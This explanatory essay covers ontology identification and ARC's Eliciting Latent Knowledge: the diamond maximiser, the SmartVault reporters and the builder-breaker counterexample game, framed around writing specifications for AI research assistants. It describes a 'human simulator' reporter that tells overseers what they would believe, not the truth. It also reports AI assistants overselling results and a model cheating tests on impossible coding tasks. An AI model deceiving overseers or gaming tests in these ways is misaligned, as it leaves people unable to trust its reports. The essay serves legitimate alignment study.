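# Writing ontology identification problems precisely enough to delegate to AI research assistants

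## What is an ontology identification problem, and what must its specification contain?

An ontology identification problem is the problem of working out how the concepts in one model of the world, usually a person's, correspond to the contents of another, usually an AI system's. The subject comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Designers state goals in terms of things they recognise, such as a diamond or a healthy patient. A system that learns its own model of the world may contain nothing that corresponds to these things, or may represent them somewhere nobody knows to look.

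Researchers have discussed the problem since at least the early 2010s, mostly in essays for one another, which can leave much for the reader to fill in. Laboratories now give research tasks to AI assistants. An assistant works from the text it receives, and someone must then decide whether its output is an answer, so the wording of the problem now has practical consequences.

### The diamond maximiser

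The standard example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Diamond maximizer* (2015), published on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Yudkowsky asked for the formula of an agent that would create as much diamond as possible if it ran on an impossibly large computer. He chose diamond because physics seems to settle what diamond is, so nobody has to settle human values first. A companion Arbital page, *Ontology identification problem*, defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

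Suppose that the programmers know about atoms and know nothing of what is inside them. They build a program whose picture of the world is a long list of atoms. Each entry carries a number for the type of atom, 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bonded to it. Counting diamond is then easy. For any state *s* of this model, let

*d*(*s*) = the number of type-6 objects in *s* whose bond list consists of exactly four other type-6 objects.

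The program can compute *d* for every future it considers and pick the action with the highest expected value. Later, its experimental data fit a world of protons, neutrons and electrons much better than a world of indivisible atoms. Nothing in such a world has type 6, so it is no longer clear what counts as carbon.

A person would say that a carbon atom was "really" a nucleus with six protons all along. On Arbital, Yudkowsky calls this step utility rebinding (a utility function is the rule by which an agent scores outcomes) and says he has no candidate formula for it. Without one, the program's behaviour depends on which worlds it can consider. If all of them consist of indivisible atoms, it cannot conclude that atoms have parts. The simplest remaining hypothesis is that a gigantic computer, built from indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the program's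 webcam. The program would then try to make diamond in the universe outside that computer. We can't predict what this would look like from our side, but it is not what the programmers wanted.

The example supplies the vocabulary. A world model is whatever a system uses to represent and predict its surroundings. An ontology is the set of things and properties in terms of which a model describes the world: typed atoms and bonds in the first model, particles in the second. A concept mapping is a function from the states of one world model to the values of a concept in another. The function *d* is one, since it takes a state of the program's model and returns a value of the programmers' concept "amount of diamond". Ontology identification is finding which parts of one world model correspond to the concepts of another, and here it means finding a function *e* that does for the particle model what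 *d* did for the atomic one. (Peter de Blanc had earlier named the change of model itself an ontological crisis.)

Programmers can face two separate obstacles. They may not know what the world is ultimately made of, and so cannot write *e* in advance. Or they may know exactly what diamond is but not where the model represents it. Yudkowsky illustrates the second obstacle with AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computer program that might be generating its sensory input. One of the best of these programs may well contain an atom-by-atom representation of the room. But the programmers understand only its output, the predicted stream of webcam bits, and have no general rule for calculating the number of diamonds from its internals. Eliciting latent knowledge, a later and better-known statement of the problem, starts from the second obstacle.

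This can happen without new physics. A realistic system would model the world at several levels, using wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and would revise that model whenever it found a more efficient one. Yudkowsky expects such a revision to break a definition of diamond long before any discovery about quarks does.

Even a successful search for *e* leaves a choice between two candidates, one that counts every nucleus with six protons as carbon and one that counts only those that also have six neutrons. They differ on carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons but forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* uses a definition that allows any number of neutrons. Writing that definition requires knowing about neutrons. The programmers in the story had never heard of them, and nothing they meant by "carbon" favours either candidate.

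### Six elements of a specification

A specification is the written statement of a problem. If someone other than its author will do the work, it must state six things: what is given, what the worker must produce, what counts as success, which answers are excluded, who judges the result, and what the work is for. Yudkowsky wrote the diamond problem as a puzzle for researchers to think about. It would be a poor specification for delegated work, and it is useful to see where it would fail.

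1. What is given. Yudkowsky grants the solver unlimited computing power and a world without rival agents, but leaves open the form of the world model in which the solver must find diamond. The form matters a great deal: in a causal model, as the LessWrong copy of his text, *ontology identification*, points out, one can at least look for "the cause of a picture of a diamond", and in an arbitrary program one cannot.

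2. What the worker must produce. The problem calls for a complete diamond-making agent, in which the concept mapping is one unlabelled component. A solver cannot tell whether a mapping for one particular model would do, or whether the task is to find a rule that yields a fresh mapping every time the model changes.

3. The condition for success. "As much diamond as possible" is a goal for the agent and gives no test of a proposed design, since nobody can run a program that needs an unphysically large computer. For the rebinding step the only standard on offer is that the result should look like common sense.

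4. The answers it excludes. An answer that satisfies the wording of a specification and misses its purpose is a degenerate solution, and Yudkowsky describes one: an agent told to want pictures of diamonds will seize its own webcam and show itself pictures. For everything else he asks only for confidence that the definition has no unforeseen maximum at things people do not see as diamonds, which rules out every wrong answer and helps a solver recognise none of them.

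5. Who judges. The judge in the text is an unnamed "we", and nobody in particular has the authority to rule on carbon-14. Yudkowsky considers letting the agent ask its programmers, and finds the original difficulty waiting there, because an agent that can no longer find carbon may also be unable to find programmers, whom it knows as things made of carbon.

6. The purpose. Yudkowsky explains why a researcher should care about the problem but gives the diamond itself no use. A use would have decided the case that the definition left open: a toolmaker has no chemical reason to refuse carbon-14, while a buyer who needs material free of radioactivity has an excellent one.

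The purpose is the easiest of the six elements to leave out, because a solver can do a lot of work before reaching a case that the other five don't cover. Yudkowsky suggests splitting the problem in two here. The first part is formal, and asks how one would redefine carbon in terms of protons and neutrons if carbon-12 were the only isotope. The second is how to notice borderline cases and refer them to somebody. The formal part is much closer to something one could delegate.

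### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, a distinction the alignment researcher Jan Leike drew in 2024. People can verify success on a crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, and experts reliably agree on the correct answers. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria for success, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

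A fuzzy task can still be easy to check. Spotting a bus in a photograph is fuzzy because nobody can write down exactly what makes an answer right, but anyone can see whether it is. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks where people also make systematic errors in judging the answer.

Counting diamond in the atomic model is a crisp task. Deciding whether carbon-14 counts is fuzzy, and so is deciding whether a mapping that fits all the known cases is the one people meant. Yudkowsky picked diamond because it was crisp, but it was crisp only because it had a definition within one ontology, and that was lost in the move to another. I think ontology identification generally involves a crisp problem in the old model, another in the new one, and a fuzzy problem in translating between them.

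Tasks that look crisp also contain fuzzy choices. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an AI system searches for bad behaviour in another model. Somebody has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read an ambiguous transcript and how to present the results. An assistant testing a concept mapping would face similar choices, such as which states to sample and which disagreements to count as errors. Whoever writes the specification can make these choices in advance. Otherwise the assistant will make them, perhaps without saying so.

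### What research assistants could do by late 2026

By the laboratories' own figures, AI research assistants are useful but uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs and 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers chose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). By Anthropic's own measure, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research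 and development work, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026).

As an outside check on Anthropic, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's main finding was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Staff used the models mostly as assistants and seldom as replacements. METR warned that the underlying index covers tasks that are easy to verify and so may exaggerate the real gain. Readers also have to take much on trust, since METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

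These measurements are strongest for crisp work. The LessWrong post *benchmarking real work* likewise argues that standard benchmarks contain too few fuzzy tasks and may therefore overstate what AI systems can do on long projects. A high success rate at monitoring training runs is poor evidence that an assistant would handle carbon-14 sensibly.

### Why the written statement matters more

A human colleague corrects much of a careless problem statement without noticing. A chemist asked for diamonds, for example, would not bring back photographs of them. An AI assistant has learned many such conventions from human writing, but the person writing the problem statement cannot count on any particular one. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that builds a test for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a hidden objective, and names the file "scheming_test.py", which can reveal the test's purpose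 to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake, and for the same reason would be unlikely to think of forbidding it.

A gap in a specification does more harm when many agents work from it. Infobae reports that in October each OpenAI researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent time per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May, and that two thirds of them ran four or more agents at once at peak times. A colleague who misreads a specification produces one wrong answer and probably asks a question on the way, but several agents with the same misreading can produce many wrong answers by evening. If the condition for success is vague, somebody must judge every answer by hand, whereas the condition only has to be made precise once. Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers under such pressure to miss more mistakes, which is part of their argument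 that errors in automated alignment research can stay hidden.

An assistant's own account of its work is a weak substitute for a test. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that oversell results, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. That is one researcher's experience, but some measurements are consistent with it. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation of Claude Opus 4.7, which reports that the model tried to cheat the tests by default on 45% of coding tasks that were impossible as written. An author who is unsure whether a problem has a solution should therefore list "no solution exists, and here is why" among the acceptable products.

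No author can foresee every gap in a specification. *Benchmarking real work* assumes this and proposes that an engineer save a rough specification before starting a job, and that an AI system turn it into an executable one after the engineer has finished, when the details are known. That works for software that somebody has already written, but nobody has yet solved ontology identification, so the author of a specification has to look for its gaps in other ways, starting with researchers' existing attempts to state the problem.

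## How does eliciting latent knowledge state the problem?

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment, published *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report that introduced the problem of the same name, or ELK. The report starts where Yudkowsky's AIXI example ended, with a model that predicts well but whose internals nobody can read. The problem is to train the model to report what it knows about the world, including what its human judges cannot see. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as closely related to ontology identification.

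### The SmartVault

The example is again a diamond, but this one already exists and needs protecting. It sits in the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system operates them. The system's main part is the predictor, a model that forecasts what the camera will show next from its recent footage and a possible sequence of actions. People judge some of the forecast videos, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure picks the actions whose forecast that model rates highest.

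Many action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake or feed the camera a false picture, and the forecast video would look as good as a video of the real diamond. The owner could install more cameras, but a sufficiently clever plan might fool them all, and "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats buying ever more sensors as an undesirable way to protect the diamond from the vault's own actions.

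"Eliciting latent knowledge" argues that the predictor must in some sense have the missing information. If it forecasts a picture of a diamond because the plan will put a screen in front of the lens, something in its computation has to reflect the screen. The paper therefore adds a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious way to train the reporter is to ask only about situations that people can judge with confidence. For instance, a weak AI could operate the vault, so that any tampering would be crude and easy to see. The hope is that the reporter will still answer honestly when the tampering is subtle.

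### Two world models and two reporters

To show why this hope might fail, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that the predictor reasons by inference in a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables, drawn as nodes, with arrows running from each variable to those that depend on it. Each node has a table of probabilities for its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Multiplying the relevant entries gives the probability of any complete assignment of values to the nodes. Inference means fixing the values of the observed nodes and working out the probabilities of the others. The predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions, and infers the rest, including the second part of the video.

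Eliciting Latent Knowledge assumes that people reason in the same way as the predictor but with a different net. The predictor might have a node for every point in space, whose value is what occupies that point. A person might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The concept mapping is easy to write in this case. It finds the points that contain the diamond and checks which of the person's values covers them.

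The desired reporter, the direct translator, applies a mapping of this kind for each node in the human net and answers from the results. The undesired reporter, the human simulator, takes only the videos and actions from the predictor, runs the human's own inference on them, and answers with what a person would believe after watching. Later papers still explain ELK through this pair, including *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which trains language models under varying levels of oversight.

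Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor is a Bayes net, though nobody thinks a large neural network literally is one. They defend the assumption on the ground that a predictor could work this way, at least in part, and a method meant to work for every predictor must also work for this one. The assumption also fills a gap in the diamond maximiser problem, where the solver did not know what form the world model would take. It helps less with specifying the mapping. In a footnote, they concede that they cannot specify precisely what the translating functions should do, or even say why such functions should exist. They rely on examples in which the right translation is obvious.

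### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a person's net has two nodes, one for whether the diamond is on the pedestal and one for what the video shows. Before watching the video, the person gives the diamond a 90% chance of staying on the pedestal.

| What the video shows | Probability if the diamond is there | Probability if it is gone | Person's belief, after watching, that it is there |
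|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary picture of the diamond | 0.9998 | 0.001 | 99.99% |
| An empty pedestal | 0.0001 | 0.949 | 0.1% |
| A hand putting a photograph over the lens | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 1.8% |

Bayes' rule gives the last column. For the ordinary picture, the value is 0.9 × 0.9998 divided by (0.9 × 0.9998 + 0.1 × 0.001), or about 0.9999. Each reporter answers "yes" if it puts the chance that the diamond is there above one half. Its loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is 0 if the answer matches the person's label and 1 if it does not. The training set is the first four scenarios below.

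| Scenario | Diamond's place in the predictor's model | Video | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody comes | Pedestal | Ordinary picture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. The vault locks a robber out | Pedestal | Ordinary picture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. A robber takes the diamond | Robber's pack | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| 4. A robber covers the lens with a photograph, then takes the diamond | Robber's pack | Hand and photograph | No | No | No |
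| 5. A robber replaces the camera feed with a recording, then takes the diamond | Robber's pack | Ordinary picture | Not in training | No | Yes |

Both reporters have an average training loss of 0/4 = 0, so training on this loss favors neither. They give different answers in scenario 5, where the human simulator assigns 99.99% probability to the diamond being safe. If this scenario were added to the training set and a deceived person labeled it, the label would be "yes". The direct translator's average loss would rise to 1/5 and the human simulator's would stay at 0, so training would favor the human simulator.

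Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved more general versions of both points in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They consider training methods that have no preference among agents that all perform optimally in training. Such a method may produce the simulator even if all the feedback was correct, as long as the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside the training situations. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that an agent can learn, then under some technical conditions every agent that performs optimally under all shifts in circumstances is the simulator. The first theorem shows that training could produce the simulator, but not how likely that is. Christiano and colleagues don't give a probability either. They say only that it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, and regard that as reason enough to look for a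 better method.

### What counts as a failure

A wrong answer from the reporter does not by itself refute a training method, because the predictor may be wrong too. Christiano and colleagues ask a critic to establish three things.

1. The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer more or less any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
2. Its answer is unambiguously wrong. The question should concern something concrete that people easily understand, and the situation should be a central example of it.
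3. The model knows that the answer is wrong. The clearest evidence is a correct forecast of an event's visible consequences together with a denial that the event took place.

An appendix that restates the whole problem in self-contained form takes the third condition further. Let *Z* be the thing in the world that the question is about, and suppose that the model gave answer *A* when *A*′ was right. The authors would find it compelling evidence that the model knew better if all of these held:

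- The question is plainly about *Z*, both here and in the relevant training examples.
- *A* and *A*′ are very different answers.
- *Z* has observable effects, which people roughly understand.
- The model understands how people talk about *Z*, and would answer correctly where people can find out the truth, if that lowered its loss.
- Good predictions depend on *Z*.
- Some feature of the model's computation tracks *Z*, and the model predicts better because of it.
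- Because of that same feature, the model's output in this case fits the actual world much better than it would fit a world in which *A* was right.

In Scenario 5, whether the last item holds depends on which question is asked. If someone asks whether the camera feed is genuine, it holds, because a genuine feed would have shown the theft and a forecast of an ordinary picture would have been badly wrong. If someone asks where the diamond is, it is doubtful, because the recording looks the same whether or not the diamond has gone. "Eliciting latent knowledge" does not offer the list as a definition of knowledge, and what "knows" means in the unsettled cases is a separate problem. The paper says a formal definition will probably come only once somebody has solved ELK.

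### The narrow version

The second condition limits the problem to questions that already mean something to the person asking and whose answers would be clear to anyone who understood what was happening. Eliciting Latent Knowledge calls this restricted problem narrow ELK. If a robber quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the real one, that is clearly theft. A critic cannot defeat a proposal with a borderline case, such as a robber who replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time with new carbon atoms over many years.

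A further appendix explains which questions matter. When people on camera look safe, the ordinary explanation is that they are safe and the camera is working. But somebody may instead have pointed the camera at a moving picture, hired actors, or built machines that look like people. In all these other cases, the scene looks normal only because someone worked to make it look normal. The reporter has to distinguish the ordinary explanation from the others, but need not explain the others. If a stranger replaced someone with a double, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" would accept the answer that the resemblance "just happened by chance", because it at least rules out the ordinary explanation.

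This avoids some old puzzles about identity. Suppose a chair stands in a room at 7:05, and by 7:06 someone has replaced it piece by piece with matching parts. People can disagree about whether it is still the same chair, but the answer "it looks the same because nothing has happened to it" is wrong either way.

The restriction removes much of the original problem. Carbon-14 is a borderline case, so a narrow reporter could presumably classify it either way. Christiano and colleagues also consider people who blame influenza on miasma, or bad air, while their AI system models viruses, but would never accept this case as a counterexample because the concept of miasma is too thin to support unambiguous statements. Yet the diamond problem was hard in the first place because an old concept matched nothing exactly in the new model. Christiano and colleagues reply that the narrow version may be enough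 for safety. If AI systems keep people safe and leave them room to become wiser, people can settle the difficult questions later, and by the time it is unclear whether anyone is alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. They think there is a good chance that this is right, and describe the plan that depends on it as rough.

### The formal statement and its limit on cost

The self-contained appendix comes closest to something one could hand to a solver. It starts from a model *M*, a loss function and an optimisation procedure that trains *M* to a low loss. The authors call the result the unaligned benchmark. *M* need not predict videos; it could label images or learn by collecting rewards. The solver must supply two things: a modified model *M*⁺, which has the same inputs and outputs as *M* but can then answer a question in natural language, and a procedure for training it with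 a similar amount of computation. The trained *M*⁺ must

1. run in about the same time as the trained *M*;
2. have about the same loss as *M* when nobody asks it anything; and
3. when someone asks a question, never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* limits the extra computation a solution can use because it predicts strong incentives to deploy whatever works best. If an honest system needed far more computation than its unaligned rival, someone would probably build the rival. The limits also rule out an otherwise natural solution, in which people and AI assistants study the world until they understand everything the predictor does. The paper considers it plausible that this would take much more computation than training the predictor did. However, it gives no figure for "similar". The main text allows "only a small amount more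 computation", and a footnote adds that the extra computation should ideally grow more slowly than the computation the benchmark uses. A researcher whose method doubles the computation needed for training could not tell from this whether it qualifies.

### The game of life

"Eliciting latent knowledge" states the problem most exactly in an appendix set in the game of life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and all other cells die or stay dead. The predictor knows these rules. It represents the world as a probability distribution over histories of the grid. When it makes observations, it discards the histories that don't fit them and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The humans in this world don't know about cells. They believe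 in a handful of types of object, such as type D, which has size 5 and moves diagonally. Each type corresponds to an exact pattern of cells.

Every question has the form "What is the probability that object *o* is at place *l* at time *t*?" Write *P*(*h*) for the probability that the predictor gives to history *h*. The appendix's pseudocode then amounts to two sums over all histories:

direct translator = Σ *P*(*h*) × (1 if *h* has the cell pattern of *o* at *l* at time *t*, otherwise 0)

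human simulator = Σ *P*(*h*) × (the probability of *o* at *l* at time *t* for a human who sees the observations in *h*)

Here the concept mapping is a table that lists a cell pattern for each object, so the right answer can be stated without appealing to intuition. The sizes of the two reporters can also be compared. As the number of cells per object increases, the table grows in proportion, while the human's rules about objects grow more slowly. For large enough objects, the direct translator may therefore be more complicated and slower than the other reporter, which makes it risky to choose a reporter for its simplicity or speed.

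Even so, the pseudocode is wrong if taken literally. Its function for human inference starts from the predictor's prior and never uses the human prior defined a few lines earlier. The human would then reason about cells, and the mismatch between the two ontologies would disappear. A human reader can correct this without much trouble, but an assistant might implement it as written. The text has a similar problem with observations. It gives the humans only total cell counts in grids of 1000 by 1000, but its sample questions ask about individual cells, and it's hard to see how such counts could reveal them.

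ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022) simplifies the example further. Two sensors, A and B, lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each fires on 0.1% of time steps. If they were independent, B would fire 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps. Scientists in the example observe this on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. They attribute the excess to a travelling object, which they call a glider without knowing that it consists of five live cells. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so it takes 100 steps to travel from A to B. The task is to find whatever inside a trained model of the sensors produces the excess, and to use it to decide whether a glider was responsible in a new case.

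This version represents the human concept as a measurable regularity, whereas the SmartVault version relies on the meaning of an English question. ARC also notes that a detector that flags anything unusual might be useful but would not solve ELK. It would reject gliders that come from a "glider gun", a pattern that emits them one after another, if no guns appeared in training.

### Where ontology identification fits

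Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for a special case of ELK in which the predictor does inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, and the main challenge is to find the correspondence. The other main difficulty they see is learned optimisation, where the predictor trains models or searches for plans to make a forecast. For example, it might train a small model of the objects in the room to save time. That model could hold knowledge of its own, and eliciting that knowledge would be another ELK problem within the first.

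*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* doubts that the two difficulties can be separated cleanly, and compares them to genres of counterexample. It is wary of research that assumes one of them is solved in order to study the other, since the hard part may fall between them and be missed. It leaves open whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of what remained. The title "narrow ontology identification" was considered and rejected, partly because the report had no well-defined way to tell when an AI system "learns a model of the world and does inference in it". The report also admits that the narrower problem may be the more productive one to work on.

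Friedl and colleagues instead assume that the agent and its developers share one set of variables, which sets ontology mismatch aside. Training can still produce the simulator, so choosing between the two reporters is a problem even when there is nothing to translate. In the worked example above, the translation from "robber's pack" to "no" is also trivial. A mismatch adds the question of what the right answer would be, and Friedl and colleagues ask what honesty could mean for a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model. An assistant asked to "solve ELK" could make progress on choosing the honest reporter without making any on ontology identification.

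### The six elements

Measured against the six elements of a specification, ELK is much closer to delegable work than the diamond maximiser was.

| Element | What ELK supplies | What a solver must still guess |
|---|---|---|
| What is given | A model, a loss function and an optimisation procedure; in the test case, two Bayes nets | Which other kinds of predictor a solution must handle |
| What to produce | A modified model and a procedure for training it | How much detail a proposal needs |
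| Condition for success | Similar cost, similar loss, and no answer that the model "knows" is worse | How similar, and how to test for knowledge |
| Excluded answers | The human simulator, described in enough detail to program | Which other bad reporters exist |
| Who judges | Human judgement | Whose judgement, and what to do if people disagree |
| Purpose | To let people choose among an AI system's plans without rewarding it for deceiving them | Whether the narrow version is enough |

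Friedl and colleagues point out that the 2021 text never specifies whom the "latent" knowledge is hidden from. They take it to mean hidden from the developers, because everything in the text concerns facts of that kind. An assistant that took it to mean hidden from the model would be working on a different problem.

Unlike the diamond maximiser, ELK has a stated purpose that gives a reason to leave out border cases. Its condition for success is harder to check than it looks, because a solution has to work for any predictor that training might produce, and no finite set of trials can confirm that. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" instead tests a proposal by looking for a possible predictor on which it fails, and relies on human judgement to decide whether one has been found.

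## How do counterexamples serve as acceptance tests?

In software, an acceptance test is a check that work must pass before the customer accepts it. Since no finite set of trials can confirm a solution to ELK, Christiano and colleagues use a game instead. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker, who may be the same person, describes a possible case in which the method would produce a dishonest reporter.

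### One round of the game

1. The builder proposes a training method. In the simplest one, people label only the videos that they can judge with confidence.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, which is a description of how the predictor and the people reason. In the standard case both use Bayes nets, and the nets differ.
3. The builder says which reporter the method should produce in that case, here the direct translator.
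4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead, here the human simulator.
5. The builder may reply that the breaker's case is implausible. The builder can ask for more detail and look for an inconsistency, or argue that training would find the right reporter after all.

If the reply succeeds, the breaker has to find another case. If it fails, the builder needs a new method, but can often revise the description of the desired reporter first.

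"Implausible" has a narrow meaning in this game: the breaker's case can be unlikely, but it must be logically consistent and physically possible. The breaker doesn't have to describe a whole world, since most facts about it, such as who is president, don't affect the method. Some possible cases are still excluded. For example, Christiano and colleagues ignore a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it outputs "banana", because they expect ordinary precautions in training to get rid of it.

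The hope is that the game will end either with a method that survives on paper and is ready for experiments, or with a test case that defeats every method anyone can think of and makes ELK itself look impossible.

### A human who sets the traps

The simplest method fails because its labels record only what a viewer would believe. The builder next proposes getting the labels from someone who knows more. A trusted person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the video.

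Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. A viewer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign of them, and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that imitates the viewer now gets this video wrong, and the direct translator gets it right.

The breaker replies with a more thorough simulator. People can understand the operator's trick once they think of it, so a reporter could check for all hundred weaknesses, as a tireless viewer would, and find number 9. It would be wrong only when the predictor had missed the trick, and then the direct translator would be wrong too. The training data again do not favor honesty. Later the vault discovers an attack that relies on unknown physics, perhaps a way of corrupting the camera's memory through its transistors, and the thorough simulator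 reports that all is well.

So the builder revises the method and has AI assistants teach people the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues make the generous assumption that the assistants are honest and as competent as their resources allow. The breaker objects that the assistants may use up all the compute ELK allows before they catch up with the predictor. The predictor learned by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters little by little to reduce its loss, but the assistants have to reach the same knowledge through experiments and arguments that people can follow. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less compute to train than one that could also explain why each protein folds as it does.

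The builder could answer by showing that people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can, but nobody has an argument for this. The builder would also struggle to catch the breaker in a contradiction, because the breaker can say "no" whenever the builder asks whether people could have learned the fact in some particular way.

The last revision lets people benefit from gradient descent too, by searching for the change to the human Bayes net that lets them predict best. People then label videos using the improved net. This is a form of imitative generalisation, a speculative method that Christiano and colleagues assume will work. The breaker points out that the best net may have no node for "diamond" or "robber", so people who adopted it would predict the video very well but have no idea how to answer the question. This counterexample shifts the objection from labels to the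 problem of ontology identification.

### A penalty on complexity

Since better labels do not seem to be enough, the builder turns to the reporter's internal structure and trains it to minimise

loss on the questions + λ × complexity of the reporter,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the labels contain no errors, both reporters have the same loss and the simpler one wins. The human simulator has to contain the whole human model and a procedure for inference in it. The direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. For a single question, such as where the diamond is, it needs only a few of these definitions. The builder therefore expects the translator to be simpler.

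The breaker generalises the objection from the game of life by making the predictor bigger. Let *n* be the size of the predictor's net, *S* the complexity of the simulator and *T*(*n*) the complexity of the translator. *S* depends only on the human net, so it stays the same as *n* grows, but *T*(*n*) has no obvious upper limit. Once *T*(*n*) exceeds *S*, the penalty favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues imagine someone using a model of low-level physics to count the people in a room. The definition of a person gets longer as the basis of the model changes from molecules to atoms to fields. They admit that the example is unrealistic and that the physical world is only finitely complex, but they expect other kinds of mismatch to have the same effect.

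The builder can penalise computing time instead. A bigger predictor may then help the translator, which can reuse inference the predictor has already done, while the simulator must do its own inference in the human model. To defeat this proposal, the breaker has to assume that the training questions require only easy inference. Some questions, such as what an encrypted message says, may be too hard for both reporters and so favour neither. Christiano and colleagues are much more hopeful about this case than about their earlier counterexamples, but they leave open whether a clever set of questions would make the translator faster than the simulator.

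Another repair uses the fact that the translator is specific to one predictor and would produce gibberish if attached to a different one. The simulator needs only the video and would work with many predictors, so the builder penalizes reporters according to how many predictors they work with. The breaker then describes a simulator that checks whether it is attached to the expected predictor and outputs gibberish if it is not. This simulator must store a description of the predictor, but the description can be short even when the predictor is enormous, just as a few physical laws cover any number of atoms.

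### A penalty on downstream variables

The predictor computes the forecast video after its other variables. A reporter that reads the finished video is suspect because an honest reporter could have read the variables for the diamond earlier. The builder therefore penalizes each reporter for all the computation needed to produce the variables it reads. The builder also penalizes the reporter's own computation, to stop it from reading only the inputs and working out everything else itself.

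Suppose a robber hides the theft behind a fake screen, and the screen rips after the robber has gone. The direct translator can report that the diamond is missing as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft. The human simulator can't do so until the predictor has also inferred the rip, because a viewer would believe the diamond was safe until then, so the penalty favours the translator.

The breaker's robber is more careful. He first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has tampered with the camera, viewers will believe the diamond is safe whether or not he steals it. A reporter can save computation by stopping as soon as it can show that either the diamond is safe or people will think it is. It therefore stops after the tampering and reports that the diamond is safe, without working out whether the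 theft happens. If this shortcut ever saves computation in training without reducing accuracy there, training may produce this reporter.

Some contestants later tried to repair the idea by fixing a small set of variables for each question, so that the reporter could not pick convenient ones. But a predictor might store a long list of sentences about the world in a private language, in an order that depends on what it detected first, so nobody could know in advance where the diamond's entry would be. If the reporter is allowed to search for the entry, the careful robber counterexample applies again.

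### What a newcomer inherits

These defeats are useful to whoever tries next. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest in early 2022, turned them into a list of nine features that a hard case may have. The table groups these features and adds the idea each group mainly defeats.

| What the breaker may assume | The idea it defeats |
|---|---|
| Translation between the nets is very complicated, and the human net is much the simpler of the two | Penalise complexity |
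| Translation takes a great deal of computation, while inference in the human net is easy | Penalise computing time |
| The predictor sometimes knows what people will believe before it knows what is true | Penalise use of downstream variables |
| The predictor's net is huge but has a short description | Penalise reporters that work with many predictors |
| Some tampering looks normal, and no later action reveals it | Add sensors or run further checks |
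| Hidden tampering has no similarity to visible tampering that people could recognise | Learn from tampering that people can see |

The assumptions in the last two rows counter hopes that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) found in outsiders' suggestions. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* restated four of these suggestions and gave one or two counterexamples to each.

A newcomer can check an idea against the table in an afternoon. The idea must work when all the assumptions hold at once, or come with an argument that some of them are impossible or contradict one another. As a general check, ARC also recommended asking what the model would do if it chose its outputs to minimise whatever loss the builder wrote down.

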